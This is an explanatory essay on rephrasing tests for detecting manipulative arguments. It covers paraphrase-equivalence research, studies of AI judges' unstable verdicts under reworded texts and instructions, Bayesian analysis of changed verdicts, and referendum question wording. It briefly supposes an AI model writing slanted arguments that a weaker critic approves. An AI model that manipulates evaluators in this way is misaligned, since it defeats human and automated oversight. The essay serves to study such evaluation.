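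A tester could also ask a language model whether two texts mean the same. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, tried this with a small Llama 3 model and found that the answer depended on the wording of the question. The model missed 9% of a set of simple, genuine paraphrases when asked whether two sentences were "paraphrases", and 35% when asked whether they were "semantically equivalent". But the stricter wording led it to wrongly accept only about 1% of the pairs that differed in meaning, compared with 9% for the looser wording. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but someone still has to choose how strict the question should be. A detector trained on a single collection of paraphrases misclassified 15% of the pairs in that collection's test set and 54% of the pairs in a harder set.

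To build the harder set, Michail and colleagues took 338 pairs of sentences that people had already rated between 4 and 5 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 5. A semantics expert and a student then independently judged whether each pair were true paraphrases. They disagreed about 56 pairs and couldn't resolve 13 of them through discussion. Only 109 of the 338 pairs counted as paraphrases, so a high similarity rating is poor evidence that two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers labelled the unresolved pairs as non-paraphrases, reasoning that it is easier to argue that two sentences differ than to prove that they don't. A tester could adopt the same rule, but might have to discard many rewrites.

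People agree even less about certainty. When Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare the certainty of pairs of texts, their agreement was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge model matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did. That makes it reasonable for measuring trends over hundreds of sentences, but its rating of a single rewrite is of little use to a tester if people can't agree whether that rewrite sounds more certain.

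Instead of checking meaning in general, a tester can check particular properties. Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, define a property $p$ as invariant under a transformation $t$ if

$$p(t(a)) = p(a) \quad \text{for every text } a$$

Their examples include topic, sentiment and the apparent age or gender of the author. They ran an older paraphrasing program on customer reviews and tweets, and used automatic classifiers to see what had changed. The classifiers attributed more of the reviews to men after paraphrasing, and counted far fewer of the tweets as hateful. The size of that drop is uncertain because the classifier had flagged too many of the original tweets, but in one clear example, the paraphrase of a tweet about "Savage Indians" left out the word "Savage".

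The purpose of a rewrite determines whether losing the word "savage" is a fault. Someone studying hate speech needs to keep the word, but someone testing whether loaded language has swayed an evaluator wants to remove it and keep everything else. This method therefore suits a tester who has decided in advance which differences to allow.

The definition requires every text to keep the property, but the benchmark compares totals over a whole collection, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. The models that Belem and colleagues told to preserve certainty could have passed such a comparison even with 40% of their rewrites distorted.

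### Why benchmark questions are an easier case

The best results for preserved meaning come from research on benchmarks, the sets of questions developers use to measure a model's abilities. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues altered questions from popular benchmarks to see whether models still answered them correctly. They counted an alteration as preserving meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to find it. An AI judge found that all but five of 2,400 altered questions, about 99.8%, met this standard. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time.

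Those 2,400 questions contained typos, missing minor words, and words that a program had split or run together, but no paraphrases. The researchers considered these errors the alterations most likely to damage a question. The few failures came from changes such as splitting "greater than" or deleting a small word like "of" from a statement about quantities.

Paraphrases by GPT-4o, which the researchers assessed separately, also did well. About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, and the raters gave the same score about 90% of the time. Seven of the eight main models lost no more than about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on any kind of paraphrase, but GPT-5 lost up to 5.7.

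These are good reasons to think models can rephrase a question without changing its answer. The standard works because the answer is known in advance and doesn't depend on the wording. Raters only have to decide whether the same answer is still correct, not whether the two versions are equally clear or persuasive.

But a paraphrase can meet this standard and still make a question easier. Both Llama 3.1 models, one small and one large, did better on the paraphrased questions than on the originals when they had no worked examples. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope well with paraphrases, or that the paraphrases may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. The percentage and count versions of the medical problem are also equivalent by this standard, since the answer to both is about 9%, but the students in Salzburg solved nearly three times as many problems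 of this kind when they had counts.

For many arguments, nobody knows the right verdict in advance. Suppose an argument that an AI model is safe relies on an experiment that "suggests" the model is honest, and a rewriter changes this to "shows". To apply the benchmark standard, a rater would have to know whether the argument deserved acceptance before and after the change, and a rater who knew that wouldn't need the test.

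A tester can still use the standard on a smaller scale by writing questions that can be answered from the original text. For the medical argument, these might include what share of sick people the test detects, and whether the conclusion rules out surgery after a biopsy has confirmed the disease. The tester can then discard any rewrite that changes an answer. This would catch the change from "finds 90% of cases" to "is 90% accurate", and probably the loss of "by itself", but it wouldn't catch the bold type.

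## What rephrasing tests of AI judges have measured

AI judges are language models that score or compare the outputs of other models. Three large studies from 2026 found that these judges often change their verdicts after a rewording, though the studies didn't all reword the same thing.

Suppose an AI judge has to assess the medical argument. To find out whether the author's wording influenced the judge, a tester could reword the argument and keep the question the same. The tester could instead keep the argument and change the question from "Is this argument sound?" to "Does the conclusion follow from the premises?" Because the author's text stays the same in this second test, a changed verdict wouldn't show whether its wording influenced the judge. It might show that the judge is unreliable, or that the questions differ. A judge that doubts the figures can answer no to the first question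 and yes to the second without contradicting itself.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reworded the texts that judges had to score. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) kept those texts fixed and reworded the judges' instructions.

### Rewording the text being judged

The Judge Reliability Harness is an open-source tool from RAND, an American research organisation. Its paraphrase test uses a small language model to change a text's wording and sentence structure in a way meant to preserve its meaning and facts. Dev and colleagues hold that a robust judge should give the paraphrase the same score as the original. They tested four judges this way, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

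In the worst case, a judge gave the expected score to only 40% of the paraphrases. According to the paper's text, this was Gemini 2.5 Pro on PERSUADE, a collection of essays by American school students. In the paper's tables, however, the lowest paraphrase result is 50% on PERSUADE and 40% on FORTRESS, a benchmark about the misuse of AI models. Each of these tests used ten texts, so the two PERSUADE figures differ by one essay. Ten texts are also too few for a precise estimate, since a judge that gives the expected score four times out of ten could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%.

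It is also strange to expect equal scores on PERSUADE. *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* describes it as more than 25,000 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, intended partly for research on writing quality. The judges scored the essays from 1 to 6. If a language model makes a twelve-year-old's clumsy sentences fluent, the argument may be the same but the writing is better, and a good judge should raise the score. A paraphrase changes word choice and sentence structure, and the testing organisation ETS, in its guide for a different essay test, lists "effective vocabulary and sentence variety" among the features of a top-scoring essay.

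Some paraphrases may still deserve the original score. Morris, Crossley and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing effective writing styles in the PERSUADE corpus*, suggest that good writing can take several linguistic forms, so a paraphrase might replace one good style with another. Somebody would have to grade the paraphrased essays to find out. Dev and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases and saw no need to edit them, but they were checking whether the texts looked like paraphrases, not whether they deserved the same grade.

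The harness's test for length bias has the same problem. The longer versions add explanation, and the researchers again expect the same score, but an essay that explains its reasons more fully may well be better.

Another difficulty is that the harness counts successes by comparing each score with an expected one, rather than with the score the same judge gave the original. If the expected score is 4, a judge that gives 3 to both the essay and its paraphrase fails the paraphrase test, even though its verdict didn't change. A judge that changes its score from 3 for the original to 4 for the paraphrase passes.

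The harness also includes a test in which judges score unchanged copies of the texts. These were the average shares of expected scores across the four judges:

| Benchmark | Unchanged copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 37.5% | 60% |
| HarmBench (harmful content) | 68% | 72% |
| FORTRESS (misuse of AI) | 83% | 57.5% |

On PERSUADE, the judges did worse with the unchanged essays than with the paraphrased ones, so the paraphrasing can't explain most of their failures there. FORTRESS is the only one of the three where paraphrasing may have made the judges much less reliable. Confirming that would require more than ten texts and a check that the paraphrases kept whatever made the originals safe or unsafe.

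The harness also tests whether judges change their verdicts when they should. For FORTRESS, a model rewrote responses to reverse the correct verdict, and the judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time on average. Without a test like this, stability under paraphrase is little evidence of a good judge, because a judge that ignored the text entirely would be perfectly stable.

### Subtracting a judge's disagreement with itself

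Language models can give different answers to exactly the same prompt. A tester who ignores this will blame the rewording for some changes that would have happened anyway. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore gave each judge the same instructions twice, as well as in two different wordings, and calculated

$$\text{loss} = \text{agreement with itself} - \text{agreement across wordings}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the instructions were identical and 79.2% of the time when they were reworded. This 20.6-point drop means that the rewording changed about one rating in five beyond the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

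JudgeSense contains 880 items in four tasks, all from existing collections with human labels. The researchers tested 25 judges and averaged the losses for each task. They then tested whether each average was reliably above 0.02, because they had decided that a smaller loss would not matter in practice.

| Task | Items | Average loss | Reliably above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence: rate a summary from 1 to 5 | 250 | 0.181 | Yes |
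| Factuality: say whether a statement is correct | 250 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference: choose the better of two responses | 130 | 0.045 | No |
| Relevance: choose the more relevant of two passages | 250 | 0.034 | No |

The 25 judges come from only eight developers, and Alibaba made seven of them. Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so they may also share a weakness. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by developer to account for this, preference and relevance did not pass. All four tasks would have passed if the judges had counted as independent evidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that they set the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

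The subtraction can also make an unreliable judge look good. Suppose that a judge gives answer $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under another. If its answers are independent, its average agreement with itself is half of $\sum p_k^2 + \sum q_k^2$, and its agreement across the wordings is $\sum p_k q_k$. The expected loss is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) - \sum_k p_k q_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

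A judge that always says yes under one wording and always says no under the other has a loss of 1. But if a rewording lowers the chance of a yes from 60% to 40%, the loss is only 0.04, even though the judge's more likely answer has changed from yes to no. Squaring makes moderate shifts look small, and noisy judges tend to have moderate shifts.

A small loss in agreement can be misleading. On the coherence task, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating 63.0% of the time when the wording was repeated and 62.8% of the time when it was rephrased. The loss of 0.002 looks like near-perfect stability, but more than a third of the ratings changed even with identical wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results from judges that gave the same rating to identical wording less than 90% of the time on a task. This rule excluded 11 of 98 results, including that one.

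Coherence may have the largest loss partly because it is the only task with five possible answers. A slight shift in a judge's assessment can move a rating from 3 to 4 but might not turn a yes into a no. When the researchers counted only whether each rating was high (4 or 5) or low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is still the largest of the four, but not by much. The small losses on the two-answer tasks could therefore leave out shifts that were too slight to change the answer.

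### Whether the instructions were equivalent

The first version of JudgeSense shows how easily a tester can mistake a change of meaning for a fault in the judge. One of its instructions for the factuality task asked whether a response contained factual errors and told the judge to answer no for accurate responses. The other instructions used yes for accurate responses. A judge that answered every question correctly would say yes under one wording and no under another, and the researchers counted this as inconsistency.

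They recognised the mistake partly because nearly every judge appeared to change its verdicts at the same rate. Different models usually have different weaknesses, so a rate that hardly varies between them probably comes from the test.

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version after review for other reasons too. They had written its 75 items into the program's code but described them as coming from established benchmarks. In tasks with two candidates, the correct one always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect.

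The new version has five wordings for each task. An automatic check confirms that the wordings ask for the same set of answers, that no answer reverses its meaning, that each wording uses its own task's vocabulary, and that no two are near-copies. None of this establishes that they ask for the same judgement. The researchers didn't have people or independent models rate the new pairs for equivalence, and they leave three doubts open:

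- A particular judge may not treat "factually correct" and "accurate" as synonyms.
- The standard for a given answer may shift between wordings, even if both ask about the same quality.
- A model may handle one wording better because it is more common in the training data, or because of how the model splits it into pieces.

The first two doubts are about what the instructions mean. The last would be a defect in the judge, because how often a phrase appears in the training data doesn't affect whether a summary is coherent.

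Some of the wordings look less equivalent than others. For preference, judges had to choose the response that was "better", "of higher quality" or "stronger". A reader could think a short answer is better for the person who asked but a more detailed one is of higher quality. For relevance, some instructions include "A or B only", while others leave out "only". A judge that adds a sentence of explanation disobeys the stricter instruction but arguably not the looser one, and an answer that the program can't read counts as a disagreement either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers 33% of the time on one side of the relevance comparison and 12% on the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the model's large apparent loss on that task isn't evidence about wording.

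The coherence instructions are the hardest to fault. All five use a scale from 1 to 5 and define the ends as "incoherent" and "very coherent". One begins "Rate the coherence of this text" and another "Score this text's coherence". A careful reader would probably have no reason to rate a summary differently under these two wordings. Since this task had the largest loss, differences in meaning are unlikely to explain all of the instability.

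### Comparing models with people

If rewording the instructions also changes people's verdicts, it may be unfair to expect more of a model. Subasic and colleagues at Upwork, a freelancing company, compared people and models. They tested five models on 33 pairings of a dataset and a judging task, using five wordings of each task's instructions, for a total of 825 conditions. The wordings were the original and four written by a language model.

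They measured agreement mainly with a statistic called Fleiss' *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The models' average kappa across wordings was 0.40 in the paper's main table, though the text also gives 0.24. When the instructions stayed the same, it was 0.89. Ten experienced freelancers rated 650 examples under the different wordings, with at least three rating each example, and their kappa was 0.80. That figure seems to include disagreements between people as well as between wordings, which makes it more impressive.

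The human study may have covered a narrower range of tasks, however. The paper labels one set of instructions as for the user study, and in all five of its wordings the task is to judge how much of a reference answer's information a response conveys. If the freelancers did only this task, the fairest comparison is with the models' kappa of 0.39 on a nearly identical one, and the gap would be about as large.

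Rewording can also affect people's judgments. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines reduced agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

Kappa can also exaggerate instability when most cases get the same answer. Suppose a judge finds 95% of responses understandable under each wording. Two wordings would then agree 90.5% of the time by chance alone, so even 93% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.26. This may have happened on the yes-or-no tasks, where average kappas ranged from 0.26 to 0.39 even though the original wording gave the same answer as the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. On tasks with rating scales, the original wording matched the majority in only 44% of cases, so the instability there is much harder to attribute to this effect.

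### "Understandable" and "easy to comprehend"

The comparison depends on whether the five wordings set the same task. Subasic and colleagues describe their rewordings at one point as equivalent by construction. But when they asked people whether pairs of instructions required the same evaluation task, the average rating was 76 out of 100. That is fairly high, but it leaves room for differences that a careful judge would notice. (They also checked embedding similarity, which averaged 0.93 and didn't predict which wordings would produce the same verdicts.)

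The paper introduces the problem with two questions about a reply in a conversation:

> Is the response understandable?

> Is the response clear and easy to comprehend?

Asking whether a text is understandable sets a lower bar than asking whether it is clear and easy to comprehend, because many understandable things are difficult. For example, a reader who takes the time can understand the percentage version of the medical argument, but the experiments with doctors and students show that it isn't easy. A judge who calls it understandable but not easy is therefore being consistent.

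Subasic and colleagues partly accept this in an appendix. They write that "clear and easy" suggests comprehension can't be taken for granted, and that this "subtly raises evaluation thresholds". But they still hold that the two questions have the same semantic content, and attribute the difference to what the wording implies in context. That seems wrong, since the second question adds a requirement. Even on their account, a judge that responds to the higher threshold has interpreted the instruction well.

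The full instructions in the appendix reduce the difference. After asking whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend", they tell the judge to answer yes "if understandable" and no "if not understandable". A judge could reasonably follow either the question or the explanation of the answers, so this wording is ambiguous in a way the simpler one isn't, but it isn't clearly stricter.

The instructions for rating a response's overall quality from 1 to 10 differ more. One version lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. Another lists accuracy, completeness and whether the answer fully addresses the question, and a third lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. An accurate but confusing response should do well on the second list and badly on the third. The models' average kappa for this task was 0.28, one of the lowest in the study. The instructions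 for judging *groundedness*, or whether the evidence provided supports a response, differ much less, and the average kappa was 0.69. One model, Kimi K2.5, reached 0.90 on that task, about as high as when its instructions didn't change.

One would expect this pattern if some of the disagreement came from the instructions. But groundedness is also more concrete than overall merit, so judges might have rated it more consistently whatever the wording.

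Changes in scores don't always affect which model looks best. On one set of conversations, rewording the instructions about overall quality never changed the ranking of four models. On a set of factual questions, 43% of the models' positions changed between wordings, even though the wordings were much more alike. If the four models were almost equally accurate, small changes in the scores could reorder them.

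### Unstable judges or different questions?

The two studies of instructions show that many AI judges change their verdicts more often when somebody rewords their instructions than when nothing changes. The coherence results in particular suggest a fault in the judges. Most of the judges were small or mid-sized models, and JudgeSense included none from OpenAI, so the strongest current models may do better. The evidence about rewording the judged text is much weaker, because the harness used few texts and didn't separate the effect of paraphrasing from the judges' other errors.

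It is less clear how much of the measured instability is the judges' fault. The direction of the changes could help show this. Suppose a judge is asked whether each of 100 responses is understandable, and then whether each is clear and easy to comprehend. If 90 are understandable and 75 of those are also clear and easy to comprehend, a perfect judge would change 15 verdicts, all from yes to no. A judge that treated the two questions as the same but was inconsistent on 15 borderline responses would change about as many verdicts from no to yes as from yes to no. Both judges would give the same verdict on 85% of the responses, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish them.

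Changes in one direction would still not prove that the questions differ. A model might answer yes more often after a certain phrase just because the two often appeared together in its training data. The tester would need to give the same pair of questions to careful people and see whether their answers shift in the same direction by a similar amount. If they do, the wordings probably set different standards for a yes. If only the model's answers shift, the cause is more likely a flaw in the model.

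Borderline cases may also explain some of the instability. Subasic and colleagues found that judges' scores matched human ratings better when the researchers kept only the cases in which more than half of the wordings produced the same score. On one dataset, the correlation with human ratings was 0.63 for these cases, compared with 0.54 when they averaged the scores from all five wordings. The discarded cases may have been ones where the right score was unclear and a slight change in wording was enough to alter the judge's score. Changed verdicts on such cases are less worrying than changed verdicts on clear ones, but a count of changed verdicts doesn't distinguish between them.

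## What a changed verdict is evidence of

A changed verdict is evidence of manipulation, but not proof of it. The evidence is weaker when verdicts often change for other reasons, such as a faulty rewrite or an inconsistent evaluator.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 arguments are manipulative, and that rephrasing changes the verdict on 60% of those. Because the rephrasings are imperfect, it also changes the verdict on 25% of the other 900. (These numbers are made up.) By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an argument is manipulative, given a changed verdict, is

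$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.25} = \frac{60}{285} \approx 0.21$$

A changed verdict raises the tester's suspicion from 10% to 21%, so nearly four out of five changed verdicts are false alarms. If the verdict stays the same, the suspicion falls to 5.6%.

If a better rewriter changes the verdict on only 5% of non-manipulative arguments, a changed verdict raises the probability that an argument is manipulative to 57%. The test still catches no more manipulation than before. But a rewriter can also cause fewer false alarms by changing less of the text. It might then change the verdict on 5% of non-manipulative arguments but only 12% of manipulative ones, because most of the manipulative wording survives.

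| Rewriter | Verdict changes if manipulative | Verdict changes if not | Suspicion after a change | Suspicion after no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect | 60% | 25% | 21% | 5.6% |
| Better | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Timid | 12% | 5% | 21% | 9.3% |

A changed verdict is equally strong evidence of manipulation with the timid rewriter and the imperfect one, because with both it is 2.4 times as likely when the argument is manipulative as when it is not. An unchanged verdict provides almost no evidence about whether the argument is manipulative.

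The conclusion also depends on the starting suspicion. If half of an author's arguments are manipulative, the chance that a given one is manipulative rises to 71% if the imperfect rewriter's version changes the verdict, and falls to 35% if it doesn't. Few people would rely on an argument that passed the test but still had a 35% chance of being manipulative.

An unchanged verdict can also mislead about particular kinds of manipulation. Suppose that 60 of the 100 manipulative arguments rely on loaded words, which the imperfect rewriter always removes, and the other 40 rely on winning agreement by small steps, which the rewriter leaves in place. If the verdict doesn't change, the chance that the argument relies on loaded words falls from 6% to zero, but the chance that it relies on small steps rises from 4% to 5.6%.

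A tester would have to estimate these rates from arguments already known to be manipulative or not, and a capable author's tricks may be harder to expose than the tricks in those arguments. Still, the calculation shows that a rephrasing can be useful without being perfectly neutral, as long as it exposes manipulation much more often than it changes a verdict for some other reason. Four proposals are meant to achieve this without an absolute standard of neutrality.

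### Naming what stays fixed

A tester can name the properties that a rephrasing preserves, such as the figures and the stated degree of certainty, and claim neutrality only for those, so that critics can check the claim. But readers also infer things that a text doesn't mention, and those inferences can change even when every named property stays the same.

Political scientists have this problem with *vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary situations in which they vary one detail. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support using force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some participants read that the country was a democracy and others that it wasn't. To isolate the effect of democracy, the researchers needed both groups to imagine countries that were otherwise alike.

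They checked this by asking participants what the country had been like ten years earlier. They call such questions *placebo tests*, because the answers should not differ between the groups. In the basic version of the vignette, the answers differed significantly on all ten background characteristics. For example, participants who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to imagine that it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Telling participants that the situation was general, not about a specific country in the news, didn't help.

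Another version of the vignette specified the country's trade, alliances and military strength. This reduced the differences in beliefs about trade and alliances but didn't eliminate them, and large differences remained in beliefs about religion, race, region, wealth and oil. Specifying a detail can even increase a difference. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if the vignette placed the country in the Middle East, the word "democracy" would have a larger effect on beliefs about religion, because a country's religion and form of government are more strongly linked there than in the world as a whole. Similarly, holding one property of an argument constant can change another. A rewriter who has to explain the word "flags" without making the medical argument longer must cut something, and might cut "by itself".

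In the most successful version, chance decided the country's form of government. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one story the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the president and the democracy both survive. On most background beliefs, the two groups of readers differed much less than in the other versions. This is similar to telling an evaluator that a coin toss chose the wording. But in another experiment, where a lottery decided which employees got free childcare, some differences remained. The researchers suggest that people who read that they had lost the lottery may have inferred that the firm offered very few places.

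All three versions of the nuclear vignette led to the same broad conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy. So a difference in background beliefs is a reason for caution but doesn't necessarily overturn a result.

Placebo questions would work for arguments too. One group of evaluators could read that the medical test "flags 9% of people without the disease", and another that it "correctly clears 91%". The tester could then ask both groups how accurate they think such tests usually are. If their answers differed, the wordings would have conveyed different things even though the figures are equivalent. But the tester can only ask about beliefs he or she thinks of, so this check is also incomplete.

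### Using many rewriters

A tester who doesn't trust any single rephrasing can collect many from different writers and compare how often evaluators accept each one. If 75% of evaluators accept the original argument but only 40% to 50% accept each of ten rephrasings, something about the original is unusual.

Using several rewriters provides stronger evidence if they make different mistakes. Suppose three imperfect rewriters each produce a changed verdict. If their results are independent, suspicion rises from 10% to 61%. If all three always make the same mistakes, it rises only to 21%, the same as with one rewriter.

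Rewriters often share mistakes. Most of the language models that Belem and colleagues tested raised a text's certainty more often than they lowered it, so the average of their paraphrases would sound too sure. Ten rewriters might also all muddle a subtle argument that its author had explained well, and the original would then stand out because it was better.

Writers with opposing interests are less likely to share a slant. Sceptical Scot's *Would Scots vote for indy?* (2021) describes an experiment in which 2,837 people in Scotland each answered one of three versions of a question about independence. The Scottish government originally wanted to use "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" in the 2014 referendum, but the question on the ballot paper was "Should Scotland be an independent country?" Many opponents of independence favour a choice between remaining in the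 United Kingdom and leaving it. According to The Herald, support for independence was just over 50% with "do you agree", about 48% with the 2014 question, and below 45% with the remain-or-leave choice.

Each side's preferred wording therefore produced more support for that side, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The spread in results suggests that wording could decide a close vote, but it doesn't show which wording is neutral. The 2014 question produced a result in the middle, but that doesn't show the question was neutral.

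Comparing versions helps more if the tester knows which way each is likely to err. Dafoe and colleagues worried that a president who survived a shooting might win readers' sympathy for reasons unrelated to democracy, so they wrote another story in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy. The effect of the shooting reversed, as it should if democracy was what mattered to readers, and the estimated effect of democracy was about the same as before. Similarly, a tester could have a supporter and an opponent of an argument each rewrite it. If the verdict changes in the same direction both times, the rewriters' opinions are unlikely to be the reason.

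### Measuring comprehension as well

A tester can ask evaluators for a verdict and also ask them questions that check whether they understood the argument. If a rewrite changes the verdict and evaluators also answer more questions correctly, the rewrite may have changed their minds by helping them understand the argument. If their answers don't improve, that explanation is less likely.

The main weakness of this proposal is that the tester can't fully measure comprehension without already being able to judge the argument. Anyone can check whether a reader knows that the medical test finds 90% of cases. But experts may disagree about how strongly a premise supports the conclusion, and then the tester has no agreed answer to mark readers against.

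It is also tempting to compare only the evaluators who understood the version they read. This can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that in every 100 readers, 20 are experts who understand the argument in percentages or counts, and 90% of them accept it either way. Another 40 understand it only in counts, and 60% of those accept it when they do. Among readers who understand, the acceptance rate is 90% for percentages but 70% for counts:

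$$\frac{20 \times 0.9 + 40 \times 0.6}{60} = \frac{42}{60} = 0.70$$

The count version seems to put people off because the harder version has filtered out everyone but the experts, although no expert's verdict depends on the format. Comparing all readers, whether or not they understood, avoids this mistake but again mixes the effect of better understanding with other influences.

### Asking the evaluator to compare

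The last proposal is to show the evaluator both versions and ask whether the difference between them justifies the change of verdict. An evaluator who rejected the medical argument when it was stated in percentages and accepted it when it was stated in counts might say, "I hadn't realised how many healthy people test positive." That is a good reason, and the tester can check it against the figures. An evaluator who said that the second version sounded more confident would be giving a bad reason.

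This proposal doesn't require the two versions to be equivalent, because the evaluator can point out that the rewriter dropped "by itself". It also works for disputes where nobody else knows the right verdict.

But it relies on the person whose judgement is in question. People often can't report what influenced them. For example, none of the participants in Honda and colleagues' study mentioned the picture that had apparently affected their choice of words. An evaluator may also defend the first verdict to avoid looking inconsistent, or prefer whichever version is more persuasive. An AI judge may give a sensible reason that isn't what changed its verdict.

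The tester can reduce the problem by having other evaluators check whether the reason would justify the change, without telling them who gave it. Their answer helps the tester decide whether to accept the argument. But to detect manipulation, the tester needs to know whether the reason caused the change, which the evaluators can't establish.

### How the Electoral Commission chose a question

The UK's Electoral Commission assesses the wording of referendum questions. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires it to give its views only on whether a question is intelligible. The Commission's own guidelines add that a question should be neutral, so it should neither mislead voters nor encourage them to favour one answer.

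In 2013, a member of parliament proposed a referendum asking whether people thought the United Kingdom "should be a member of the European Union". Streeter (2013) told Parliament that the Electoral Commission found the question easy to understand, but saw a risk that it would leave voters unsure whether the country was already a member. The Commission suggested "remain a member" instead. Some participants in its research thought that phrase had positive or negative associations, but there was no evidence that it changed how they would vote.

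The government adopted this wording in a 2015 bill, with the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" and the answers "yes" and "no". The Commission tested the question again through 5 focus groups, 24 in-depth interviews and 65 shorter ones, and consulted campaigners, academics and experts on plain language.

People still found the question easy to understand, and the Electoral Commission (2015) judged it "not significantly leading". But some people it consulted thought the question was biased, because it mentioned only remaining and made "yes" the answer for the status quo. The Commission feared that this perception would make the result seem less legitimate, especially if the country voted to remain. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and having voters choose between remaining and leaving, and the government agreed.

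So the Commission changed the question mainly because people thought it was unfair. Opinion polls give some evidence that the wording also affected how people answered. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* reports two polls that gave different wordings to different parts of their samples. In one, the lead for staying in the EU fell from 18 points to 10 when a choice similar to the Commission's replaced "yes" and "no". In the other, it fell from 27 to 18. Splitting the samples made these figures less precise, but the two changes were very similar. But YouGov's *EU referendum wording* (2015) found that it made little difference whether staying in the EU was the "yes" or the "no" option. Perhaps the original question's failure to mention leaving mattered more, though these polls don't show whether it did.

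These results are a reason to be cautious about two of the proposals for rephrasing tests. The original question passed its comprehension check but may still have favoured one side by several points. The 2013 participants' reactions showed no sign of this effect, perhaps because interviews and focus groups include too few people to detect it.

The new question also had problems. Kenneth Armstrong, a professor of European law, argued that "leave" was ambiguous, because a country that left might still follow many EU rules under a new agreement. He also asked whether a question should treat the options alike or start from the status quo and put the onus on those who want change. Renwick and Hazell, in *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, thought the new wording was balanced for a voter in the polling station but perhaps not for the campaign, since "leave" made a better slogan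 than "remain". They also noted that many members of the public who wrote to the Commission had apparently followed the lead of UKIP, which wanted to leave, and that the Labour Party made no official submission.

A wording that is fair in one referendum can be slanted in another. In the Commission's 2013 research, participants thought the question that offered a choice between "remain" and "leave" was the most neutral of those tested. By 2021, the EU referendum had given those words strong associations in Scotland, where many supporters of independence had voted to remain in the EU and might not want to vote for an option called "leave".

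### From questions to arguments

A procedure like the Commission's is harder to apply to arguments, because an argument is supposed to favour its conclusion, while a referendum question shouldn't favour either answer. Someone who reads the medical argument should become less willing to operate on the basis of a positive result, and a rewriter who removed that effect would have ruined the argument. Reviewers would have to decide whether a rephrasing sways readers more than its reasons warrant, which they can't do without judging the reasons.

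Ireland has tried to present arguments neutrally. For the 1995 divorce referendum, an official commission sent every household a leaflet with arguments for and against. According to a parliamentary debate published by CVCE, a research centre on European history, the commission had two senior barristers write the two sets of arguments. A permanent legal framework followed in 1998, and later commissions advertised arguments for and against each proposal.

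The All-Party Oireachtas Committee on the Constitution's *Sixth Progress Report* (2001) concluded that this was not enough. The committee compared voters to a judge hearing a case, who needs the facts and also a debate between "the champions on both sides". It observed that people who know little about a subject weigh an argument partly by the standing of whoever makes it. A neutral summary removes that information.

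Leaving out the arguments for and against a referendum proposal was no more clearly neutral than summarising them. The *Referendum Act, 2001* redefined the Referendum Commission's main task as giving a general explanation of a proposal, without those arguments. politicalreform.ie's *In place of the Referendum Commission* (2011) called the resulting information "arguably biased", because a body that can only explain the rationale for a proposal has little to add to what the government has written.

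A tester could ask an argument's author and a critic to approve the same rephrasing. If both approve, neither has noticed that it gives the other an advantage. But a manipulative author has good reason to reject any version that removes the manipulation, and can insist that the missing part was essential. Whoever settles the dispute then needs a view of what the argument's content is.

The procedure also depends on a capable critic. If an AI model wrote the argument and no available critic understands the subject as well, the critic may approve a slanted version for the same reason an evaluator would be misled by it.
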